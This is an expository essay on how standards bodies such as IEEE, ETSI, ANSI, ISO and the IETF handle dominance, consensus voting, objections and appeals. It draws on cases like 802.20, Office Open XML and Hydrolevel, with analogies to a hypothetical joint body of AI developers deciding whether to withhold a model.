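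Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* reported that Qualcomm, for its part, accused Intel and Motorola of stalling the project because it competed with WiMAX. Motorola replied that it had appealed to make the group follow its own rules. Both sides could have been right, since a company can have a sound procedural objection and also profit from the delay. The IEEE 802 Executive Committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) gave instructions to address any attempt at dominance, whether by forcing a standard through or by deliberately blocking one. An AI developer on a joint body could abuse a withholding decision in the same way if a rival's model were under review.

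Finding neutral people to carry out those instructions was difficult. When the executive committee's members disclosed their interests in October, only two of those present had no apparent conflict, and those two reviewed everyone else's disclosures. In the end, seven members were conflicted or had recused themselves, leaving eleven. The Standards Board had meanwhile decided to replace all the working group's officers, according to Government Technology.

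The most useful reform was a new definition of affiliation. Members had to name anyone who had supported or would support their participation, financially or materially, directly or indirectly. They also had to name the ultimate parent of any company they listed, and the IEEE published the answers. A member whose contract forbade disclosure had to get a waiver or give up the vote. A member who made a false declaration could lose privileges, and so could others with the same affiliation, which gave sponsors a reason to make sure their consultants declared their affiliations truthfully.

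IEEE's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation* shows how much this definition matters. The list has about 195 entries. By employer, Samsung had the largest group, with 25 people to Qualcomm's 23. But another ten people who worked for themselves or for other firms, including the former chair, declared an affiliation with Qualcomm. That made Qualcomm's group the largest, with 33 people, though this was still only about 17% of the list, far below any ceiling that ANSI mentions. The list also relied on accurate declarations. The committee overseeing the group first put independents and unaffiliated consultants in their own bloc, then investigated and moved all of them out.

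In July 2007 the overseers replaced individual votes with one vote per company or other entity, cast by a member it chose, so an entity could no longer gain votes by adding people. In Microwave Journal's *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE 802.20*, the new chair said that cooperation had improved and that voters had agreed unanimously to send the draft to a ballot. Two years after the suspension, the Standards Board approved the standard by 14 votes to none with two abstentions, according to IEEE 802's *Final 802.20 Oversight Committee Report*.

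However, the reform made it harder to check whether dominance had ended, which became a problem when the overseers wanted to return to normal voting. One member thought the group should first establish that it had ended. In the email thread *need UC-EC second for Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* (2008), a recused member who signed as Bob doubted that anyone could do so. The original investigation had relied on patterns in individual votes, and the new system produced no such patterns.

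### When a large share is not dominance

A dispute in another IEEE group, 802.11, which writes the standards behind Wi-Fi, shows that a company's share of voters does little to settle whether it dominates a group. In March 2008 a member alleged that Broadcom employees were voting as a bloc. The group's new chair investigated, and *Investigation of Allegation of Dominance in 802.11* (Kraemer, 2008) reports that Broadcom had 11 of the 66 registered voters at the main disputed session, or 16.7%. Qualcomm's share of the 802.20 list was almost the same, although the two lists do not measure quite the same thing.

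Kraemer recommended no sanctions. The disputed change to the draft needed 75% approval, and an informal poll had split 26 to 27 with 14 abstentions. Even if all 11 Broadcom voters had opposed the change, removing their votes would have raised support to only 26 of 42, or 62%. A Broadcom engineer said the company sent so many people because several meetings ran in parallel, and that they moved between rooms as the topics required. Kraemer suggested using electronic attendance records to discourage people from changing rooms just before a vote.

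Kraemer could not tell who had voted, because the attendance system recorded who had registered for a session, but people could vote without registering. He also asked whether the IEEE had a clear enough definition of dominance. He worked for Marvell, another chip maker, so he had a stake in the question, but his arithmetic is correct. The clearest difference from 802.20 was that nobody he interviewed suggested that anyone in 802.11 had hidden an affiliation.

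### ETSI: votes weighted by turnover

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), like CEN and CENELEC, writes European standards at the Commission's request. Companies can join ETSI directly, and in weighted votes a member's weight rose with its turnover in electronic communications. The rules therefore allowed a multinational, without recruiting extra voters, to outvote a national standards body that represented a whole country's consumers, small firms and public authorities.

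The case for weighting votes by turnover is that large companies pay higher fees, do much of the technical work and have to build the networks. But companies with higher turnover also have more at stake in a standard, and so more reason to bend it in their favour. The method is also hard to defend if the text will have legal effect for people who have no turnover.

Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, only representatives of national standards bodies may now accept or refuse a Commission request for a standard, approve the new work it needs, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. Companies can still propose text and argue for it in technical groups. This goes further than a ceiling on interest categories because it takes the final vote away from companies. Its effect depends on the national bodies, however, and a national delegation that relies on the same companies' engineers may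 end up with the same position.

### Dual_EC: dominance by expertise

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST included it in its 2006 guidance as one of four recommended methods. It relied on two constants, and anyone who had chosen them with a secret mathematical relationship could predict later output from a small sample and so read messages the keys were supposed to protect.

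Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility publicly in 2007. NIST left the method in its guidance until September 2013, when press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had put a back door in the standard. NIST then advised people to stop using it.

A limit on seats would not have solved this problem. NIST did not decide its guidance by a vote of interest categories, and even on a balanced committee the NSA might have held one seat among many. The NSA's influence came from knowing more about cryptography than almost anyone else involved, and from the trust this earned. In 2014 an outside review for NIST recommended that it hire more cryptographers. The reviewers concluded that NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when warranted.

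ANSI's definition of dominance is broad enough to cover such a case, since "superior strength" can reasonably include superior knowledge. But the written complaint would have been hard to support, because the complainant would have had to show that the agency's influence shut out fair consideration of other views, while the agency held the information that could prove it. A joint body on frontier AI would have a similar problem. The developer whose model is under review knows the most about it, and the other members could defer to that developer even if it had no vote.

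### The case against strict balance

Critics of strict ceilings usually object first that the ceilings can keep the engineers who know most about a product off the committee, since those engineers tend to work for its makers. If a safety committee can find only ten members from outside the industry, the one-third rule limits it to five members from the makers, however many qualified engineers the makers could supply. The committee may then miss a defect that a sixth engineer would have noticed.

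A standards body that wants to add makers has to find more outsiders to stay balanced, and it may settle for nominal members, who count toward a category but rarely read the drafts. Such members probably follow whoever seems best informed, often a maker's engineer. The membership list would then look balanced even though the makers had gained influence.

Strict limits can also be unfair to people who really are independent. For the final ballot on 802.20, IEEE 802's *802.20 Sponsor Ballot Procedure* gave Qualcomm, Intel and every other listed company one vote each, but put more than 30 independents, consultants and other participants into a single bloc. The bloc included a retired person, an electricity company and a national water commission, which had no obvious reason to agree. If one member objected with a comment, the whole bloc's vote counted as a rejection. Grouping these participants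 was a reasonable defence against hidden sponsors, but it gave each of them less say than a company with its own vote.

Allied's lawyer went further and questioned whether members needed to be impartial. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument, he said that NFPA members openly represented interest groups, and that the NFPA itself described the right to instruct them how to vote as a privilege. On that view, a company that brought more partisans was only using the process effectively, within its rules. The Court disagreed, reasoning that antitrust law lets competitors write standards together only on the understanding that they will do so in a nonpartisan way.

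The best reply to the argument from expertise is that experts can be heard without a vote. The Court told Allied that it remained free to put accurate scientific evidence before the NFPA and argue for it vigorously. ANSI's rules also let a working group of makers' engineers write the draft. Under the ceiling, the sixth engineer can still explain the defect, but her employer doesn't get a larger share of the decision on whether to fix it.

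Nominal members are a more serious objection, because a ceiling cannot ensure that members read the material. ANSI asks standards bodies to find users with technical knowledge whenever possible, but outsiders may also need independent technical advice. A standards body that could not afford to pay for that advice might do better with a few well-prepared outsiders than with a full set of nominal members. A ceiling is still worth having because it is easy to check and stops the crudest kind of capture. But it would not clearly have stopped the steel producers, Qualcomm's share was well below it, and it had no bearing on the NSA's influence. In 802.20, the IEEE made more progress by finding out who was paying the members.

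## Consensus: how agreement is counted and objections are answered

A standards body has to decide how much agreement is enough to approve a standard. A unanimity rule would let one member block a standard, while a simple majority rule would let 51% of a committee ignore the other 49%. Consensus falls between the two, and standards bodies determine it in different ways. ANSI gives an example of an acceptable rule that combines a turnout test with a two-thirds vote. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, requires two-thirds approval and also caps the share of negative votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules that computers use to communicate over the Internet, tries to avoid counting votes.

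### How few members can carry a standard

In ANSI's example, abstentions count towards the turnout test, which requires ballots from more than half the consensus body, but not towards the two-thirds approval test.

In a consensus body of 30 members, 16 ballots are enough to meet the turnout test. If four of those 16 members abstain, approval requires two-thirds of the remaining 12 votes, or eight. Eight members, 27% of the body, can therefore approve a standard while four oppose it, four abstain and 14 never reply. If no one abstains, approval requires 11 of the 16 votes, or 37% of the body.

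Under the turnout test, a vote against a standard can cause it to pass. Suppose 15 members have returned ballots, with eight in favour, three against and four abstaining. The ballot fails because 15 is one short of a majority of the body. If a fourth opponent now votes no, turnout reaches 16 and the standard passes, because eight of the twelve votes for or against is exactly two-thirds.

Eight members out of 30 are hardly substantial agreement. The usual defence is that people who ignore a ballot mostly don't mind the result, and that requiring approval from most of the whole body would let absent members block everything. This is reasonable for a committee of volunteers revising a test method, but less so for a small group with a lot at stake. On a joint body of five AI developers, three ballots would satisfy the turnout test, and if one of those three companies abstained, the other two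 could decide for all five.

### ISO's cap on negative votes

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Countries that take an active part in a committee are its P-members and must vote on its drafts, but other countries may vote too. ISO shares its procedures with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, and ISO (2026) scheduled a single edition for both organisations to take effect on 5 October 2026.

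Under that edition, ISO and IEC approve a draft if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative (ISO/IEC, 2026). They exclude abstentions from both calculations and set no minimum turnout. They normally apply both tests twice, first in a 12-week enquiry and then in a six-week vote on the final text.

The 25% cap on negative votes is often harder to meet. If 24 P-members split 16 to 8, the draft has two-thirds support, but a third of the votes are negative. It would need at least eight more votes from other countries, all in favour, to bring the negative share down to 25%. A draft with only two-thirds support among P-members can therefore pass only if a higher proportion of the other countries' votes are in favour.

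Both tests also depend on whose votes ISO counts. When several committees shared a working group, ISO used to apply the two-thirds test only to P-members of the committee that administered the project. ISO concluded that this could under-represent the other committees and now counts the P-members of all the committees, with one vote per country.

A committee has to reach consensus before a draft goes out to these ballots, and the chair judges whether it has. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide which interests are important and whether their opposition is sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but the opponents have no veto. If the leaders are unsure whether there is consensus, they may treat a two-thirds vote of the P-members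 as sufficient.

### Rough consensus without a count

The IETF relies much more heavily on the chair's judgement. It has participants but no formal members, so it would be hard to say who could vote. Its working groups do most of their business on public mailing lists, where they look for "rough consensus". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all.

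Suppose an engineer objects that a proposed protocol is clumsy and a more elegant one exists. The others may agree with her but answer that they already have working code for the clumsy protocol and switching is too risky. If the chair finds that the group has considered the point and has a good reason for its choice, there is rough consensus, even if the engineer is still unhappy. The chair owes her an explanation, and she can appeal.

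At meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The chair uses the hum to judge which option has more support and therefore where to start discussing objections. Resnick prefers humming to a show of hands because it is less likely to make people think they are voting.

This approach can produce results that no vote count would allow. If 100 people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone answers the warning. In another case, five active experts may agree on a design, and a disappointed colleague may recruit 100 co-workers to demand his own. If the chair asks the recruits for their reasons and gets no reply, the five can still have rough consensus.

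Resnick's test would probably have defeated Allied Tube at the NFPA's 1980 meeting, because the steel group's 230 recruits never explained their opposition to plastic conduit and the expert panel had already examined the fire risk. The test would have offered less protection in the IEEE's 802.20 group, whose chair turned out to be a Qualcomm consultant, because a chair who decides which objections count can help a sponsor more than twenty extra voters can.

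Resnick's account is also partly an argument for reform. He wrote that IETF decisions increasingly looked like votes, but his text did not change the organisation's rules. An older IETF document described rough consensus as the group's "dominant view" and said that 51% was too little and 99% was more than enough. Resnick rejected percentages because they can hide a minority's valid objection.

The last row of the table applies each rule to the ballot of 30 members described earlier.

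| | ANSI's example | ISO | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members of the consensus body | National standards bodies | The chair, after open discussion |
| Minimum turnout | More than half the members | None | None |
| Approval test | Two-thirds of yes and no votes | Two-thirds of P-members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | The group has addressed every objection |
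| Eight yes, four no, four abstentions | Passes | Fails on the cap if only P-members vote | Depends on the four objections |

### Why a negative vote needs a reason

ANSI and ISO also partly follow the IETF's approach, since neither normally counts a negative vote without a stated reason. ANSI requires standards bodies to warn members of this on the ballot. An unexplained negative vote still counts towards turnout, and the standards body must report it to ANSI, but it is left out of the approval test unless the body's own procedures include it.

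This can change the result. Suppose the 12 yes-or-no votes split seven to five in favor, so the standard has 58% and fails. If two of the five opponents gave no reasons, it has seven votes out of ten, or 70%, and passes.

The justification for requiring members to explain a no vote is that a committee cannot resolve an objection it has not heard. Without this requirement, a member could block a rival's product indefinitely without giving a reason that others could check or answer. The requirement is one-sided, though, because members who vote yes do not have to explain themselves. It is also a weak defence against packed committees, since a sponsor can give all its recruits the same paragraph to submit.

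ANSI accepts a wider range of reasons for objecting than ISO and the IEC do. Under ANSI's rules, the comment must relate to the proposal, but it may be procedural or philosophical, and the member doesn't have to suggest a remedy. ISO and the IEC want comments "of a technical nature". If it is unclear whether a comment is technical, a committee officer must contact the country within two weeks, and the organisation's technical management board settles any remaining disagreement.

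ANSI's version seems better for a withholding decision because some objections may not be technical. A member might object that the group should not be deciding the matter, or that the decision would mainly hurt small firms. Both versions cause trouble if a member must keep its reason secret. A company that has found a dangerous capability in its own model may be unable to describe it in writing to competitors, and its negative vote would then not count under either rule.

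### What happens to an objection

ANSI's rules require a committee to try to resolve relevant objections from the public as well as from voting members. An objection counts as resolved only if the objector accepts the proposed solution or withdraws the objection. The committee cannot treat her silence as a change of vote. Its written reply must give reasons and tell her that she can appeal.

When the committee recirculates unresolved objections to the consensus body, it must describe its attempts to resolve them and include any substantive changes to the draft. Members may then change their votes. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which describes how the Laser Institute of America develops its laser safety standards, also lets members who missed the original ballot vote at this stage.

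Recirculation matters most in a close vote. A standard that passed by eight votes to four would fail if one supporter changed sides after reading an objection, leaving it with seven of twelve votes. It would also fail if one of the four members who had abstained now voted no, because eight of thirteen is under 62%. Members who never meet depend on recirculation even more. NIST, for example, gathers evidence of consensus for its American National Standards through a canvass, a written poll of interested parties. A voter may not learn of someone else's objection until the recirculated ballot arrives.

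Finally, the standards body reports any unresolved objections to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, unless it is an Audited Designator and approves its own standards. The Board checks how the committee handled the objections, not who was right, so a committee can send a thoughtful critic a polite but unconvincing reply and still comply.

ISO's duties are similar until the last ballot. Its committees must respond to all comments on earlier drafts, though ISO and the IEC say they need not resolve them successfully. Once the final draft is out, the committee can no longer make technical changes. If the draft passes, ISO keeps the comments for the standard's next review, so a country that finds a serious fault at this point must persuade enough others to reject the whole text.

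A joint body of AI developers could copy most of ANSI's sequence, but recirculation depends on every voter being allowed to read every objection. If an objection described how to misuse a model, the body would have to restrict the objection to cleared members, and then either let the others vote without reading it or exclude them from the vote.

### The vote on Office Open XML

ISO's vote on Office Open XML in 2007 and 2008 put great strain on both the vote count and the treatment of objections. Office Open XML is the file format behind Microsoft's .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files. A competing format, OpenDocument, had become an international standard in 2006, and some governments were starting to favour open standards for their documents. Microsoft therefore had a strong commercial reason to seek the same status for its format. Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted the format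 in December 2006 and submitted the text, about 6,000 pages long, to ISO and the IEC through a fast-track procedure that skipped the usual committee drafting.

The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and the format failed both tests. Of the 32 P-members that voted yes or no, 17 (53%) were in favour, five fewer than required. Of all 69 national votes, 18 (26%) were negative, one more than the cap allowed. Most of the opposition came from the active countries, with 15 of the 32 P-members voting no, compared with three of the 37 other countries.

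By then there was already a dispute over who had joined and when. Several countries had become P-members shortly before the ballot closed, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted in favour. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said this was a mistake. The Swedish Standards Institute annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden ended up abstaining. Joining late to vote for a business partner's product was itself apparently within the rules, as packing the meeting had been at the NFPA.

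The national bodies had also sent in about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. Ecma grouped them and prepared 1,027 responses. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider these. At eight hours a day, they had less than two and a half minutes for each one. They discussed a minority of the responses and settled most of the others in a single written vote.

Countries then had until 29 March to change their votes, which amounted to a second ballot. Of the 32 P-members, 24 (75%) voted in favour, and 10 of the 71 national votes (14%) were negative. The format passed both tests, but it would have failed if three of those 24 P-members had voted no.

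Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. In August 2008 the management boards of ISO and the IEC dismissed the appeals, and the standard came out that November.

Supporters could point out that the process had worked as designed. The first ballot stopped a flawed text, Ecma offered changes, and countries reconsidered. The critics' best evidence is the Geneva meeting, where the committee disposed of hundreds of objections in one vote and so answered them only formally. ISO's percentages could not show whether a country changed its vote because Ecma had fixed the text or because of commercial pressure.

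### What consensus costs in time

Under the 2026 Directives, even an uncontroversial international standard spends 38 weeks in voting and comment by default: 12 for the proposal, eight for a committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final vote. Drafting, editing and meetings take additional time. A committee can cut the 38 weeks to 20 if it shortens the vote on the proposal, omits the committee draft and needs no technical changes after the enquiry. For an urgent market need, ISO and the IEC also offer a Publicly Available Specification, which is faster partly because it requires less agreement. It can pass by a simple majority of P-members in an eight-week ballot.

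Commercial conflict can add many months to these minimums. Participation in the IETF changed rapidly as the Internet became a business. In *Standard Setting Committees*, the economist Timothy Simcoe (2012) linked a slowdown in IETF standard setting between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain from the standards. An earlier version (Simcoe 2010) contains a model of why such conflicts cause delay, along with detailed estimates.

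In the model, each committee member sponsors a technology, and all of them must agree on one. New versions keep appearing, so some delay is useful because it produces a better standard. In each round, the member with the best technology makes an offer, which may include a concession *b* to each of the *k* other members. They accept a technology of quality *x* if

π(*x*, 0) + γ*b* ≥ β*V*

Here π(*x*, 0) is what a member gains from the standard when someone else's technology wins, *V* is the value of continuing to bargain, and β discounts that value for the wait. The share of the giver's loss from a concession that the recipient gains is γ, which lies between 0 and 1. The sponsor makes the offer only if π(*x*, 1) − *kb*, its gain from winning minus its loss from all the concessions, is also at least β*V*.

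Under these conditions, the committee keeps arguing while quality is below a minimum level. It argues for too long only when members gain privately from winning and concessions compensate the losers less efficiently than cash would (γ < 1). Otherwise, it stops at the right time.

A group of AI developers would probably meet both conditions. Withholding a model costs its owner sales and may help rivals, and competition law would make it risky for those rivals to pay compensation. Resnick objects to "horse-trading", in which two engineers each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves both technical problems unresolved, but Simcoe's model implies that a committee that forbids such trades will take longer to agree. For safety decisions, Resnick's concern seems more important, since a warning that someone has traded away may still be correct.

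To test the model, Simcoe collected 3,521 draft proposals submitted to IETF working groups from 1993 to 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that had been revised at least once. He measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net in the year before a draft arrived. Private-sector participants rose from about half of the IETF in 1993 to over 80% in 2001.

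Groups with more commercial participants might also have had harder technical problems, which would cause delay without any conflict. Simcoe controlled for this by using the IETF's "nonstandards", documents that go through the same publication process but receive no official endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. He estimated how much more strongly delay rose with commercial participation for standards than for nonstandards. Because authors might have moved a contested draft onto the nonstandards track to avoid a fight, he counted words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version to indicate which track they had originally intended.

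Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, so the 30-point rise during the 1990s corresponds to about eight months. The effect was larger for technologies close to users' applications, where innovation was faster and standards were more likely to affect companies' own products. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, which Simcoe took to mean that they were less able or willing to make concessions.

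The estimates assume that nobody contests nonstandards, and an email address is a crude measure of commercial interest. The estimates also do not compare consensus with other ways of deciding, so they do not show how much time a simple vote would have saved. But they suggest that conflict explains only part of the delay. Published standards took an average of 774 days and nonstandards 595, so the IETF needed more than a year and a half even for documents that companies had little reason to contest.

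The IETF has become slower since then. Perkins (2024) found that the median time to publish one of its documents rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2022, although the documents had not become much longer. He suggested growing technical complexity or the maturing of the technology as possible causes. In an independent study published by the RFC Editor, which also publishes the IETF's documents, Christian Huitema reported that a sample of documents from 2018 took an average of three years and four months. Working groups accounted for two years and ten months of that, and the later IETF-wide review took only three to four months. Most of the time therefore goes into developing the text and reaching agreement within the working group, but these figures don't show how much goes into each.

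Figures for published documents also leave out abandoned proposals. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, criticise research on innovation for a similar omission and use IETF records to study how people select and abandon ideas. In Simcoe's earlier sample, proposals that expired without publication had lasted an average of 487 days, so a group can spend well over a year on a proposal without reaching agreement.

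Some of this delay may still be useful. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe consensus as a war of attrition in which the sponsors of better proposals tend to hold out longer. Waiting can therefore help a committee select a good proposal, but if the delay does too much harm, the committee would do better to pick one at random immediately. They also consider letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks, even one who knows nothing about the proposals' quality. A body deciding whether to withhold a model could appoint such a person in advance to limit how long its members can hold out, but it would still need a rule for what happens to the model while they argue.

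## Appeals, interpretations and audits: checks after the vote

A member who loses a vote can still complain that the committee broke its own rules, and so can an outsider whose objection the committee rejected. Under ANSI's system, the standards body, an ANSI committee and ANSI's Appeals Board can each hear the complaint. ANSI also audits the bodies it accredits, even when no one complains.

### Appeals inside the standards body

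An appeal goes first to the organisation that made the decision. Each accredited body must have a written procedure for appeals against its actions and its failures to act, such as not answering a comment. A body can set reasonable deadlines for appeals against its actions, but people may appeal against inaction at any time. ANSI's *Rights to appeal in the American National Standards Process* adds that a body need not hear appeals when it announces a project. Someone who objects to the project itself may therefore have to wait for a draft before appealing.

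An appellant must have a direct and material interest and show that the body's conduct has harmed or will harm them. A manufacturer whose product fails a new test can do this easily, but a consumer group may struggle because the harm to each person it represents may be small and some years away.

Standards bodies are required to hear only procedural appeals, but these include claims that a technical issue did not get due process. An engineer can appeal on the grounds that the committee ignored her test results, but she has no right to a hearing if it considered them and drew the wrong conclusion. A body may choose to hear technical appeals too, but ANSI will not hear a further appeal on technical grounds.

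Any appeal fee must be reasonable and fixed in advance, and an appellant must be able to ask for a reduction or waiver. According to ANSI's training slides on appeals, a standards body should treat appeals as a cost of doing business and cannot make the loser pay all the fees. ANSI does not approve the amounts, but it would hear an appeal about whether a fee complied with its rules. These limits apply only to fees, and an appellant may also have to pay a lawyer and spend weeks on the written case.

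The committee that voted on the standard cannot be the only judge of an appeal. A separate, impartial panel must make the final decision, and the standards body's staff may not sit on it. ANSI says panels commonly have three to five members and recommends letting the parties object to a panel member's conflict of interest. Both sides get equal time, and neither may rely on facts outside the written record.

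Some bodies suspend the disputed decision during an appeal. At AAMI, which writes standards for medical devices, a properly filed appeal suspends the original action until the appeal is resolved or considered. This keeps a standard from taking effect before the appellant's hearing, but it also gives opponents an easy way to delay it. If a joint body of AI developers had the same rule, a developer could sell a withheld model while the appeal was pending.

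### Appeals to ANSI

If ANSI's Board of Standards Review approves the standard, ANSI notifies the objectors who completed an appeal inside the standards body. They have 15 working days to appeal to the Board. An objector who skipped the internal appeal normally cannot appeal to the Board, unless the standards body denied her the right to an internal appeal.

ANSI charges $1,200 to file an appeal and can reduce or waive the fee for hardship. A panel of Board members hears the case. Each side may send up to three speakers and has 30 minutes in total. The panel can then ask questions for as long as it likes. Nobody may record the hearing. The panel deliberates in private and issues a written decision later.

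Complaints about accreditation go to the Executive Standards Council instead.

| Complaint | Who hears it first at ANSI | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI approved or refused a standard | Board of Standards Review | 15 working days |
| ANSI accredited or reaccredited a standards body | Executive Standards Council | Typically 15 working days |
| An accredited body does not follow its procedures | Executive Standards Council | None |
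| An Audited Designator acted wrongly | Executive Standards Council | Set by the Council's procedures |
| An approved standard should lose its status | Board of Standards Review, or the Council for an Audited Designator's standard | None for the Board |

The loser can appeal any of these decisions to the Appeals Board, which is harder to persuade. Its members first vote by letter ballot on whether the appellant has made a plausible case that the lower decision was clearly wrong. If not, they dismiss the appeal without a hearing. After a hearing, either side has ten days to ask them to reconsider the result.

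Most of the people who decide appeals in this system work for organisations that write standards. ANSI's list of Appeals Board members includes people from the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, the semiconductor body JEDEC and UL Standards & Engagement. They know the rules well, and ANSI's conflict-of-interest procedures are meant to keep them off cases in which they have a stake. But their organisations receive similar complaints, which may make them sympathetic to the standards body. ISO and the IEC also decide appeals internally, and their management boards dismissed all four countries' appeals over Office Open XML.

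The public can ask ANSI for a copy of a decision, but ANSI does not seem to publish a count of appeals or their outcomes. Individual cases therefore show what an appeal can achieve, but not how often appellants win.

### A standard reversed over an unanswered complaint

In August 2026 Andrew Sulner, a forensic document examiner and lawyer, won an appeal against ASB 155, a standard developed by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. The standard set minimum training requirements for forensic document examiners, who study handwriting and other features of disputed documents. Sulner had appealed to the Board of Standards Review on 29 May, and the panel suspended ANSI's approval of the standard while it considered the case.

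For 20 years, the two documents on which the Academy based ASB 155 had allowed examiners to train full-time for two years or complete the equivalent part-time within four. Sulner said that the new standard removed the part-time option because examiners who had trained full-time dominated the consensus body. The Academy denied removing the option. It also told the Board that two earlier appeal panels, one of them in a dispute over a different standard, had upheld its position on dominance (American Academy of Forensic Sciences, 2026).

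In January 2024, Sulner and six other commenters made a written claim of dominance, which obliged the Academy to test for it. At the hearing on 6 August 2026, the Academy could not point to any investigation. Its representatives suggested that the directors might have considered the claim, but had no minutes or letters to prove it. The decision, ANSI (2026), reversed the approval for that reason, without deciding whether anyone had dominated the committee.

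On another point, the panel rejected Sulner's complaint that the Academy had never contacted three organisations that he said represented part-time trainees. It said general publicity was enough, since the record did not show that any organisation had asked for information and been refused.

The Academy had defended its balance by saying repeatedly that ANSI approved its interest categories. The panel also rejected this argument, explaining that ANSI had only checked that the categories met minimum requirements. The Academy still had to decide whether they suited a standard on training, where an examiner's own training might be relevant. By the same reasoning, a saw committee made up of makers, dealers and testing laboratories could not defend its categories by citing its accreditation alone.

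The appeal corrected a clear breach, but only about two and a half years after the complaint. The Academy's own appeal panel had not corrected it, and the Board of Standards Review had approved the standard without evidence of an investigation. The approval process therefore depended on an objector willing to argue the case again.

Sulner asked the Board to send the standard back on the understanding that only restoring the four-year option would satisfy him. The panel did not require that change, saying it had no authority to direct technical content. The Academy can investigate the claim, document its findings and resubmit the standard, apparently without changing the text.

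An ANSI appeal can still change a standard's content if the text breaks one of ANSI's policies. Lift and Access reported that the Board upheld two appeals against the A92 standards for mobile elevating work platforms, such as scissor lifts. One disputed provision let users modify a machine only with the manufacturer's permission. The Board found that this and the requirements for a "Manual of Responsibilities" violated ANSI's ban on commercial terms. It gave the committee's sponsor 30 days to submit a plan for changing the standards. These appellants got a change to the text because, unlike Sulner, they could cite a rule about what a standard may contain and not just one about how to write it.

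### Withdrawal for cause and audits

Someone who discovers a problem after the deadline for an appeal can ask ANSI to withdraw the standard "for cause". She must again show that the standard has harmed or will harm her, and the $1,200 fee applies. The standards body has 30 days to respond, and she then has 30 days to say whether she wants to continue. If she does, the Board of Standards Review votes by letter ballot to withdraw the standard, keep it, or order further action and decide the standard's status in the meantime. An outsider can challenge a provisional standard through the same process.

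The substantive grounds for withdrawal are the same ones on which the Board can refuse to approve a standard. A breach of due process is a ground for withdrawal only if the Executive Standards Council has already found the breach through an audit or appeal, so an outsider with a procedural complaint may first have to win their case before the Council.

ANSI's Audit Director examines accredited bodies periodically, and can make an extra visit at the Council's request after an appeal or in other special circumstances. The auditors check whether each body still follows the procedures that ANSI accredited. For these audits, the body must keep records showing that it complies with all of ANSI's requirements, and must keep records on withdrawn standards for at least five years.

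An auditor with a complete file can find a missing reply to an objector or a committee with too many manufacturers. Hidden influence is much harder to find this way. An audit of the IEEE's 802.20 group, for example, might have found nothing wrong with a membership list that omitted the consultants' sponsors. Audits also normally review work a body has already done, so they mainly help by making its staff more careful next time.

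### Bodies that approve their own standards

Audited Designators skip the Board of Standards Review, so audits matter more for them. Before granting the status, the Council invites public comments on the application and considers a recent audit. If the Council approves, the body signs a contract with ANSI for at most two years at a time. ANSI does not strictly apply the new entry criteria to bodies that had the status before it tightened its rules in 2024, but it reviews their conduct when they apply for renewal.

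For each standard it approves, an Audited Designator declares to ANSI that it followed its procedures and completed any appeals. It must also decide whether the standard is unfair or contrary to the public interest, which the Board decides for other bodies. It pays for its audits and must cover ANSI's costs, including legal fees, if someone sues ANSI over one of these standards.

The case for this arrangement is that a body with a long clean record probably needs less supervision, and that the Board's time is better spent on other bodies. The promise to cover ANSI's costs also gives the body a financial reason to be careful. But that promise protects ANSI, not an outsider whom the committee treated unfairly. An outsider can complain to the Executive Standards Council but cannot appeal to the Board, as Sulner successfully did, and ANSI does not guarantee her the in-person hearing that other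 appellants get. If a joint body of AI developers gave its most experienced member the same freedom, that member would judge its own models, checked only by later audits.

### Hydrolevel: an interpretation used against a competitor

Even a properly adopted standard can cause harm if someone misinterprets it. Standards bodies answer questions about what their texts mean, and a customer or inspector may treat the answer as part of the standard. The Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) shows how a competitor can exploit these answers.

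The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers that many states and cities have enacted. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel automatically when the water fell too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

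John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME's staff referred the letter to Hardin, who could answer without consulting the subcommittee as long as the reply was "unofficial". His reply, sent on ASME stationery, warned that a device with a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

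Hydrolevel found out and asked ASME for a correction in 1972. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. He stayed out of the discussion of Hydrolevel's complaint but helped draft an important sentence of the response, which confirmed the intent of the first letter. ASME's review gave Hydrolevel little protection because someone with an interest in the result still had influence over it.

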